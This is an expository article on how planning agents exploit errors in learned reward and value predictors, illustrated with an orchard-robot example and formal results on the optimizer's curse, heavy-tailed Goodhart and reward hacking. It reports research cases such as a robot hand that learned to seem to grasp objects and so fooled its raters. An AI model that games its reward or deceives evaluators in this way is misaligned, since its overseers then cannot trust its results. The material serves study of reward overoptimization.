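# Coherent proxy concepts and exploitable noise in learned reward and value predictors

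## How planners use learned predictors, and two ways a predictor can be wrong

A planning agent is an artificial system that compares several courses of action before it takes one. To compare them, the agent needs a score for each plan, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula that gives the right score. For example, people can recognise a good summary far more easily than they can define one. Engineers therefore train a *predictor*, usually a neural network, on recorded outcomes or human ratings, and the agent ranks its plans by the predictor's scores.

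Such a score can differ from the plan's *true value*, which is how good the plan is by the standard its designers intended. All learned functions make errors, but errors matter more here than in a weather forecast because the agent acts on the plan with the highest score, so it is more likely to choose a plan that the predictor overrates. The predictor may have learned a consistent concept that differs from the intended one, or it may have learned the intended concept but make scattered mistakes in applying it.

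### The planning loop

Most planners repeat four steps:

1. Propose candidate plans, each a sequence of actions.
2. Predict where each plan leads, using a dynamics model: a network that takes a state and an action and returns the likely next state.
3. Score the predicted outcomes.
4. Execute the best plan, or only its first part, and start again from wherever that leads.

The simplest version, random shooting, draws the candidates at random. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) describes a controller that generates K random action sequences, adds up the reward along each predicted path, and carries out only the first action of the sequence with the highest total before planning again. Frequent replanning limits the harm from a poor dynamics model because a new observation replaces the prediction at each step. Researchers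 still use the method for its simplicity, as in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026).

In both of those systems the task comes with a reward function, and the network learns only the dynamics. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) also replaced most of the reward function with a learned one. Their agent collects apples in a simulated 3D arena. Human contractors watched short clips and drew a curve over each to show how good every moment was, and a network learned to reproduce the curves from the images. The planner sampled 128 random trajectories of 100 steps, took the one with the highest predicted return, executed its first 50 actions and planned again. A planner's *search budget* is the number of candidates it scores before choosing one, and it varies a lot between systems. A driving agent in *Learning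 Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) scores only 15 sequences per round.

The apple agent's predictor is a *reward model*: it estimates the immediate reward, or the human rating, that an outcome would receive. Planners often need a second predictor, because they can look only a limited number of steps ahead and much of what matters may come later. A *value function*, also called a critic, estimates the total future reward to expect from a state. A robot standing at the gate of a full orchard earns no reward at that moment, but its position has a high value. With a horizon of H steps, a planner that uses both predictors computes

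$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,\hat r_h \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\hat v_H$$

where $\hat r_h$ is the predicted reward at step h, $\hat v_H$ is the predicted value of the place where the plan stops, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what lies further off.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) builds an agent around essentially this sum. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. The agent draws action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, shifts the distribution towards the better ones, and repeats this a fixed number of times before executing the first action. Later candidates therefore cluster around sequences that the predictors scored highly, whether or not those scores were accurate.

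The two predictors also have different training targets. A reward model learns to match observed rewards or ratings. The value function in TD-MPC2 learns to match the observed reward plus a discounted value estimate for the next state, computed by a slowly updated copy of the value function. An overestimate for one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing system that plans by searching a tree of possible moves. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Older tree searches evaluated the end of a branch by playing random moves from there, but MuZero uses its learned value function, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) points out. Go gives a reward only when the game ends, so for most of a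 game the evaluation depends almost entirely on the value function.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which moves the search into training. Its world model generates short trajectories and predicts their rewards, a critic estimates the reward that would follow, and an actor network learns to choose actions that score well on these estimates. When the agent acts in its environment, it samples an action from the actor with no lookahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, calls this background planning, as opposed to planning at decision time. Errors in the critic still affect what the agent does, but only through what the actor learned during training.

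The simplest search is *best-of-N* sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. It needs no dynamics model and skips step 2, because each candidate answer is already the outcome. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses best-of-N to test a reward model without the complications of further training, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) still describes it as a strong baseline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as one of two ways to optimize against a learned reward model. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward.

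### Two predictors in an orchard

Suppose a company trains a fruit-picking robot in an orchard where every ripe fruit is red and every unripe fruit is green. The planner proposes picking routes, and a reward model scores each route by predicting how many ripe fruit it will bring in. The company has two reward models, A and B, that err in different ways. A counts red fruit. B counts ripe fruit, but its count for each route has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one fruit.

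On fresh plans from the training orchard, A makes no mistakes and B makes them constantly. Any ordinary accuracy test would favour A.

The robot then moves to a new orchard, where one tree bears ten fruit that are red but unripe. Five per cent of the candidate plans lead to that tree. Each ordinary plan yields at most nine ripe fruit, all red, and no unripe red ones.

With predictor A, the tree scores ten and everything else scores nine or less, so the planner picks the tree whenever it is among the candidates. Searching more candidates raises the chance of this from about 40% with ten candidates (1 − 0.95¹⁰) to about 99.4% with a hundred. The robot then drives to the tree and picks all ten fruit without dropping any, but none of them are ripe.

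With predictor B, the tree scores about zero. It could beat a nine-fruit plan only if the two errors differed by nine, which is more than six standard deviations of the difference and practically never happens. B's failures look different. Between a plan that yields nine ripe fruit and one that yields eight, B ranks the worse plan higher about 24% of the time. The winning plan also tends to have a score above its real harvest, because a lucky error helped it win. The company loses a fruit here and there, in no pattern anyone could name. (B gets off lightly because its errors are small beside the differences between good plans and bad ones. An occasional error of twenty fruit would be another matter.)

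Predictor A has learned a *coherent proxy concept*, which is an unintended feature that the predictor tracks consistently, including in new situations, in place of the intended one. Predictor B has *exploitable noise*, which consists of prediction errors with no common pattern. Choosing options by their predicted scores tends to pick out these errors.

A predictor's error on a plan can have a part that depends on a recognisable feature, here the number of red unripe fruit, and a part that does not. A and B are the extremes, since A's error has only the first part and B's only the second, but a predictor can have both. For example, a predictor C that counts red fruit and also has B's random error would rank the bad tree above a nine-fruit plan about 76% of the time. Other errors are intermediate. If a predictor overcounts only when low sun falls on wet leaves, its error is regular but seems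 too narrow to call a concept.

### Goal misgeneralization and failures of capability

The robot with predictor A resembles a well-studied kind of agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, an agent that had always found the coin at the far end of a level still ran to the far end when the coin was elsewhere. They distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimize.

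Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent pursues some reward function, and in the second it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. They say this requires a training environment varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easily met in practice, but neither guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy.

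Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any learning system and define it more strictly. In their definition, the system received correct feedback in training and has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, but still behaves consistently with some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well.

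In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops working. Shah and colleagues show both failures with a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. The distinction matters mainly because the second kind of failure can be worse. The stuck agent scored around zero, while the agent that followed the wrong partner scored well below zero.

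When a planner has separate parts, its skill comes mostly from the dynamics model and the search, and its goal comes from the reward model and the value function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the reward model has a systematic bias, a better dynamics model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a better map of the new orchard would let robot A take a shorter route to the unripe tree.

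Exploitable noise fits the definition of goal misgeneralization poorly, even when it has serious consequences. Robot B has kept its skills, but no alternative goal explains its choices. Saying that it pursues "whatever predictor B scores highly" does not identify such a goal, because that description fits every planner of this kind. We also cannot use it to predict which plans the robot will choose without consulting B itself.

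Failures of capability and failures of goal are harder to tell apart inside the predictor than in the agent's behaviour. A reward model is usually trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce given labels, and Langosco and colleagues observe that the two kinds of failure are hard to distinguish in that setting. They point to the dispute over adversarial examples, which are inputs that small, deliberate changes cause a network to misclassify. These errors may be defects in the network, or they may reflect real patterns in the data that people do not notice. A reward model's errors could likewise look scattered to an engineer but follow a pattern that the engineer cannot see.

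### Ambiguous labels and biased labels

A network can learn a coherent proxy concept from entirely correct labels. In the training orchard, "red" and "ripe" described the same fruit, so every correct label fitted both concepts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many reward models can fit the same human feedback, even with unlimited training data. Which concept the network learns then depends on its tendencies. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended objective, or that provide reward more often along the way.

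The labels can also be consistently wrong. Suppose the company's raters had judged ripeness from photographs, by colour alone, and some red fruit in the training orchard had been unripe. Predictor A would then accurately predict the raters' labels, including the mistaken ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a real case in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only flat renderings of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically models evaluators who see only part of the outcome and estimate the rest, and proves that their feedback can produce this kind of failure.

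Labels can be biased even when raters are careful. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to base the curves on the distance to the nearest visible apple, so a model that predicted those curves perfectly would have led the agent to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers anticipated this and added a hand-written bonus of 100 points for when the predicted reward rose high and then dropped sharply, which indicated that the agent had eaten the apple.

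Occasional mistakes by tired raters are a different problem, since they tend to cancel out over many labels or leave scattered errors like B's. They cause bias when many raters make the same mistake.

New data affect the two origins differently. If careful raters score plans for the new orchard, they give the unripe tree a zero, which reveals A's error. If the raters still judge by colour, they give the tree a ten, and A still agrees perfectly with the labels. Ambiguous data fit the intended concept and the proxy equally well, but biased data fit the proxy better, so collecting more biased data strengthens the proxy. Shah and colleagues call ambiguous feedback underspecified and biased feedback incorrect, and by their definition only underspecified feedback can lead to goal misgeneralization.

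It can be hard to tell the origins apart after the fact. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. Shah and colleagues, who list the case only as a possible example, first suggest that the feedback was ambiguous. The tuning data may have held few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed in private correspondence that raters disagreed about these questions, which made the rewards noisy.

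## What selection does to each kind of error, and the four Goodhart effects

Robot B's winning route tended to score above its real harvest, even though predictor B was right on average about every route. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens whenever someone takes unbiased but imperfect estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest estimate.

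### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares N plans that all have the same true value v, and that plan i has the score v + Xᵢ. The errors X₁, …, X_N are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Since the plans differ only in their errors, the planner picks the one with the largest error, and the winner's score exceeds its true value by E[max Xᵢ] on average. A short argument gives an upper limit for this quantity. For any t > 0,

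$$e^{\,t\,E[\max X_i]} \;\le\; E\big[e^{\,t\max X_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}E\big[e^{\,tX_i}\big] \;=\; N e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality), and the second because the largest of several positive numbers never exceeds their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Xᵢ] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, so

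$$E[\max X_i] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

For σ = 1, the actual overestimate is about 1.54 with 10 plans, 2.51 with 100 and 3.85 with 10,000. The formula gives limits of 2.15, 3.03 and 4.29. Searching a thousand times as many plans, 10,000 instead of 10, makes the actual overestimate only about 2.5 times as large.

The curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie Δ apart, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The published figures were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. The expected overestimate falls from 0.85 at Δ = 0 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 (the original paper had 0.22) and 0.07 at Δ = 3. The chance of picking the best option rises from a third at Δ = 0 to 73% at Δ = 1 and 98% at Δ = 3.

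The overestimate is largest at Δ = 0, but a wrong choice there loses nothing because the options are equally good. At Δ = 3 a wrong choice would lose a lot, but it almost never happens. The curse therefore mainly harms people who use the winning score as a forecast. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decision-making published over a decade in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two estimated the benefit of a policy with a method that this effect makes too optimistic. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post by Scott Garrabrant, recommends choosing with one measure and forecasting with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine-learning engineers do this when they set aside part of their data for testing.

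In most searches the candidates differ in true value as well as in error. Let V be a plan's true value and U = V + X its score, both measured from the average plan so that their means are zero. If V and X are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, then

$$E[V\mid U] \;=\; U\cdot\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

The fraction is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U, which is the slope of the line that best predicts V from U. When the two standard deviations are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average plan is luck. If both are 1, the winner's expected true value is 1.09 with 10 candidates, 1.77 with 100 and 2.72 with 10,000. The candidate with the highest true value has an expected value of 1.54, 2.51 and 3.85 in those cases, so on average the planner misses some of the available value but still gains from searching more candidates.

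Multiplying every score by the same fraction corrects the forecast without changing which plan scores highest. Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, which combines each estimate with prior expectations. Their correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because noisier scores should be shrunk more. The planner would then need to know which scores are noisier.

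### How a value function accumulates overestimates

A planner that consults a reward model suffers the curse once, when it chooses. A value function can suffer it repeatedly during training, as Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, explained. They studied Q-learning, a method that learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards the target

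$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum in this formula selects by predicted score, so the target inherits the optimizer's curse. Thrun and Schwartz assume that the errors in Q are independent and uniformly spread between −ε and ε. If n actions in the new state are equally good, the target is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, the bias is two-thirds of γε. It disappears if one action is so much better than the rest that the error ranges do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in board games, where few moves are good.

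The learner then stores the inflated value and uses it to build targets for earlier states. This can mislead a robot that earns a reward of 1 only at its goal. The correct value of the best action L steps before the reward is γ^L, so each step towards the goal should raise the value. Far from the goal the rise is tiny, because γ^(L−1) and γ^L are almost equal. An overestimate larger than this rise can make the farther state look better than the nearer one, and the robot may turn around. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that for a path of 60 steps with five actions per step, ε must stay below 0.0094 whatever the value of γ. This limit assumes the worst case, in which all five actions look equally good during the update.

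Their experiments agreed with the theory. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and they tried six ways of representing its value function. Even the best failed completely when γ was 0.98 or more. In a network that did moderately well, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value could be above 1.

Errors that average to zero thus become consistent optimism. A reward model trained on human ratings avoids this problem because its targets do not include a maximum over its own estimates. A value function's optimism is systematic, but it is not a coherent proxy concept. It comes from the training procedure and is strongest in states where many actions have similar values, and those states need not correspond to any feature of the world. Thrun and Schwartz suggest building targets from longer stretches of observed reward,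 so that the learner's own estimates contribute less.

### Selection with a coherent proxy

Robot A, whose predictor counts red fruit, loses its harvest for a different reason. Its predictor is exactly right about every ordinary plan, so selecting among those plans does no damage. The robot loses fruit only when the candidates include a route to the tree whose fruit is red but unripe. The chance of this is 1 − 0.95^N, as before, so if a nine-fruit plan is also available, the expected loss is about 3.6 fruit with 10 candidates and 8.9 with 100. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds less than a tenth of a fruit, because the robot already drives to that tree almost every time.

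For a harmful plan that makes up a fraction p of all candidates, the chance of finding it reaches one half at roughly 0.69/p candidates. This is about 14 when p is 5%. If only one plan in 10,000 led to the tree, a planner that scored 100 candidates would find it about 1% of the time, and a planner that scored 100,000 would find it practically always. Engineers who tested the robot with the smaller budget could easily conclude that its predictor was fine. (A planner that refines its best candidates, as TD-MPC2 does, may get there sooner, because a partly successful route to the tree attracts further proposals in the same direction.)

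Garrabrant's advice to check the winner with a second measure works only if the two measures have independent errors. A second predictor trained in the same orchard would probably also have learned to count red fruit, so it would also give A a score of ten. The error that separately trained predictors have in common is called *shared error*, and averaging their scores does not remove it.

### Heavy tails and KL penalties

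Robot B gains from more search because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution, so a higher score is stronger evidence of a better route. To get a score of 12 from predictor B, a route with nine ripe fruit needs an error of 3, and a route with eight needs an error of 4, which is only 3% as likely. At a score of 15, the errors must be 6 and 7, and the larger error is only 0.15% as likely as the smaller one.

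The result is different if the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x³. At a score of 109, the nine-fruit route needs an error of 100 and the eight-fruit route an error of 101, which is 96% as likely, so the score carries almost no information about the harvest. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), and *light-tailed* otherwise.

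Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about this contrast in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider plans whose score U = V + X exceeds a threshold t, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of these plans grows without limit as t rises. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, their average true value instead approaches that of unselected plans. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

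If the errors are independent of true value, however, selecting by score does no worse on average than choosing at random. Every plan then has the same distribution of errors, so a better plan is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Heavy-tailed noise of this kind can remove all the benefit of search, but it cannot make the average result worse than a random route's. Robot A's result of zero fruit is worse than that, so it requires errors that are larger on bad plans.

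El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. In one of its examples, the options with the least true value have the largest errors, and maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The effect of optimization therefore depends on how errors relate to true values as well as on the tail.

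Kwa and colleagues were chiefly interested in language models, where engineers try to contain a faulty reward model by keeping the trained system close to the original one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to earn reward from a reward model fitted to human ratings. The usual objective subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$E[U(\pi)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

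Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, this penalty can fail completely. The proof constructs a model that behaves like the original nearly all the time. It takes the answers whose reward exceeds a large threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. Since each of them earns more than t, they add about c or more to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

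$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and we want to raise the average reward by at least 10. With t = 1,000, the new model raises the probability of answers with rewards above t from one in a billion to 1%, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original model. With t = 1,000,000, these answers need a probability of only 0.001%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The same method can raise the average reward by any amount while keeping the divergence as close to zero as we like. If true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the model still gives its ordinary answers almost every time. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same change at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

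The proof shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case true value might grow too. They also point out that a bounded reward prevents the problem but has drawbacks in some tasks. For example, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

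To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, they tested two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the results looked close to normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are also the least like what a language model would write. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high reward. Giving the best one a probability of 1% would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The evidence favours light tails, but it covers only two small models from before mid-2024, and the search could examine only a minute part of all possible sequences. They also measured the tail of the reward and inferred the tail of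 the error from it.

Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as language models optimized further against a reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses *overoptimization* only for this stage, in which more predicted reward strictly lowers true reward. Overoptimization should not occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues therefore conclude that the errors probably depend on true value, although they allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails.

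Kwa and colleagues also give an example of how little the errors need to depend on true value for selection to stop improving it. Let V be normal with standard deviation 1. Plans with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors of standard deviation 2, and all other plans have no error. The scores are then unbiased at every level of true value, and no error is heavy-tailed. But a score of 10 almost always belongs to a mediocre plan with a large positive error, since an error of about nine is far more common than a true value of 10. However high the threshold, the selected plans never become much better than V = 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the noisy plans with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. This could easily happen to a planner whose predictor was accurate on familiar plans and erratic on a class of unfamiliar ones that were not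 especially good.

### What the exploitability theorem proves

The results so far depend on how errors are distributed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks a more general question about planners that use a learned dynamics model. Suppose one model describes the true environment and another is the planner's approximation, and let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The paper calls the pair *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

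$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

In other words, the learned model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The main theorem is that a pair of models is always exploitable if each model ranks some policies above others, the two models don't rank all policies identically, and the set of available policies contains an open subset. This last condition means that the set includes some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities.

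The proof uses the direction in which a small policy change raises J most steeply. If this direction differs between the two models at some policy, then some small change raises J under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the change are a misranked pair. If the direction is the same throughout the open subset, it is the same for all policies, because J is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot match throughout an open subset and differ elsewhere. The two models then rank all policies identically, which the theorem has ruled out.

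Restricting the planner to good policies does not help, because the theorem still applies to the policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable value. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic. The same argument covers two reward functions in a fixed environment, which gives Skalse and colleagues' (2022) earlier theorem about reward hacking. This version applies to the orchard robots' reward models. Neither version directly covers a learned value function, whose errors need not correspond to those of any single dynamics model or reward function.

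The theorem proves less than the title might suggest. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and it guarantees only that some pair of policies is misranked. A planner might never compare those two policies, and the misranking may be trivially small. The theorem does not apply to a planner that scores a fixed list of 128 action sequences, because that planner compares only a finite set. For reward functions, apart from degenerate cases, there is always some imperfect substitute that misranks nothing in a finite set. The paper gives a counterexample showing that no such guarantee exists for dynamics models. Robots A and B both have exploitable predictors in the theorem's sense, even though one picks nothing edible and the other occasionally loses a fruit.

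A second theorem deals with size. Let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Call a pair ε-exploitable if the two models disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in both directions. This cannot happen as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

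For example, if a model has δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, the total reward is at most 10, and no misranking can exceed about 0.83. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the limit on misranking rises to about 50, out of a maximum total reward of 100. The bound is tight, meaning some pair of models reaches it, so a planner that looks far ahead can lose half of the achievable reward with a model that is almost right at every step.

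### Garrabrant's four effects

*Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) later made the definitions more formal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In both works, someone has a goal V but can only select on or act on a proxy U.

*Regressional* Goodhart covers the optimizer's curse and related effects. The proxy U equals the true value V plus noise X, so selecting for a high U also selects for a high X. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man would probably not play as well as the best player, who is 6′3″. Garrabrant regards this effect as the most benign of the four because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice. It is also unavoidable unless the proxy is perfect.

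*Extremal* Goodhart occurs because worlds with an extreme proxy value may differ in kind from those in which people observed the correlation between proxy and goal. The tallest man on record owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version, in which the proxy U and the goal V are correlated normal variables, but only points within a large circle around the origin are possible. Taking the highest U from a growing number of samples at first improves V too. Eventually the choice ends up near the point on the circle where U is at its maximum and V is zero, because the boundary now determines the outcome instead of the correlation.

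Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two types. In *model insufficiency*, the relationship between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the learner's model is too simple to capture it. For example, a straight line may fit the observed range well but fail beyond it. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself is different outside the observed range, so even a perfect fit to the old data would not help.

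*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. If V causes U, or a third factor causes both, the two are correlated, but raising U by some other route doesn't change V. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, for example, but practising basketball won't make someone taller. Garrabrant's test for this effect is whether it disappears when one only selects cases with a high U, rather than producing them. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest case is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes the grades without the pupils learning more.

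*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal, W. If that agent knows that selection will be based on U, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. For instance, aspiring basketball players might lie about their height.

### Where the two kinds of error fall

Garrabrant's categories describe what selection does. Neither he nor Manheim sorts predictor errors into coherent proxies and noise, so most of the following mapping is inference.

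The safest match is between noise near the training data and regressional Goodhart. Predictor B fits the regressional model exactly, because its score is the true harvest plus an independent error. Accumulated overestimation in a value function begins the same way, but it is more harmful than Garrabrant describes, because errors from each round of selection carry into the next and can reverse the ranking of actions.

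Far from the training data, noise probably causes the extremal Goodhart effect. Predictors tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, and a long search will find the inputs where the errors are largest. If the plans there are mediocre, this resembles the example with uneven errors above, and the top score no longer indicates the best plan. Whether errors grow fast enough for this to happen is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the predictor.

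A coherent proxy is extremal when the planner leaves the region where the cue and the goal agree. The tree with ten unripe red fruit is an example. Predictor A learned a relationship that held throughout the training orchard but fails in the new one, which resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's change in regime. But selection only partly explains this failure. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse that optimization causes, and here the company moved the robot to an orchard where the relationship already failed. A robot that chose its plans at random would go to the tree one time in twenty, and selection made it almost certain to go there.

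Causal Goodhart occurs when the planner produces the cue itself. Suppose the robot could spray green fruit with red paint. The predicted harvest would rise but the real one would not, because paint makes fruit red without making it ripe. This could happen even in the training orchard, where every naturally red fruit is ripe. Gao and colleagues link causal Goodhart to "observational overfitting", in which an agent learns to rely on features of its observations that merely accompany reward.

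Whether a Goodhart effect is causal or extremal depends on what we count as the thing being selected. Painting fruit is an intervention on colour to an engineer thinking about individual fruit, but to the planner, "spray the fruit" is a candidate plan. The planner selects it for its high score, and it lies in a region where redness no longer indicates ripeness. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this overlap, and observe that the same mistaken belief about causes can lead to a causal effect under intervention and an extremal one under selection.

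The right response still depends on which effect is present. If the effects are only regressional, the planner should keep taking the top-scoring plan, and more search will improve the result. For extremal effects, Garrabrant recommends stopping short of the maximum, for example by quantilization, which draws at random from the better-scoring options. For causal effects, one option is to check whether the cue brings about the goal before letting the robot act on it.

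### Is the planner an adversary?

A fruit seller who dyed unripe fruit to attract the robot would be an adversary in Garrabrant's sense, because he would have his own goal and a reason to corrupt the cue. The planner is not an adversary, because it has no second goal W and finds high-scoring errors only by looking for high scores. Garrabrant also mentions adversaries inside a search process. In his example, a search for a way to reach Mars, the adversary serves its own goal by proposing a superintelligence that gets people there and also kills them. A planner that draws its action sequences at random has no part that proposes plans to serve its own goal.

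Manheim and Garrabrant define the adversarial category more broadly. It includes *cobra effects*, named after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. In their model, the regulator (the party who sets the metric) adds an incentive to an agent's original goal G_A, so the new goal is G_A + M, where M is the regulator's metric. In the "non-causal" variant, the agent's own selection pressure then produces regressional or extremal effects. If we set G_A to zero, the agent pursues only the metric, as a planner does. By this reading, which Manheim and Garrabrant do not propose, a planner is a limiting case of the adversarial category, but the damage still comes through regressional or extremal effects.

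The difficulty of placing the planner illustrates a later complaint about the taxonomy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and refers to agents, while at least two of the others have statistical definitions. This makes it hard to show that the four categories are mutually exclusive or cover every case, though the post accepts that there may be no single formalism that does better. In a reply, a co-writer of the 2018 paper agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He argued that every failure involving several agents is fundamentally one that a single agent could also suffer, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, calling the planner an adversary explains why an error was found but doesn't identify the kind of error.

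The post's other main objection is that regressional Goodhart should not be called a Goodhart effect. If taller players really are better on average at every height, then height remains as good a measure among the tallest as it was before. The post would reserve "Goodhart" for failures beyond those expected from an imperfect correlation. Under that stricter definition, predictor B's ordinary mistakes would not count as a Goodhart effect, but the unripe tree and the painted fruit still would.

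## Arguments over whether a planner works against its own evaluator

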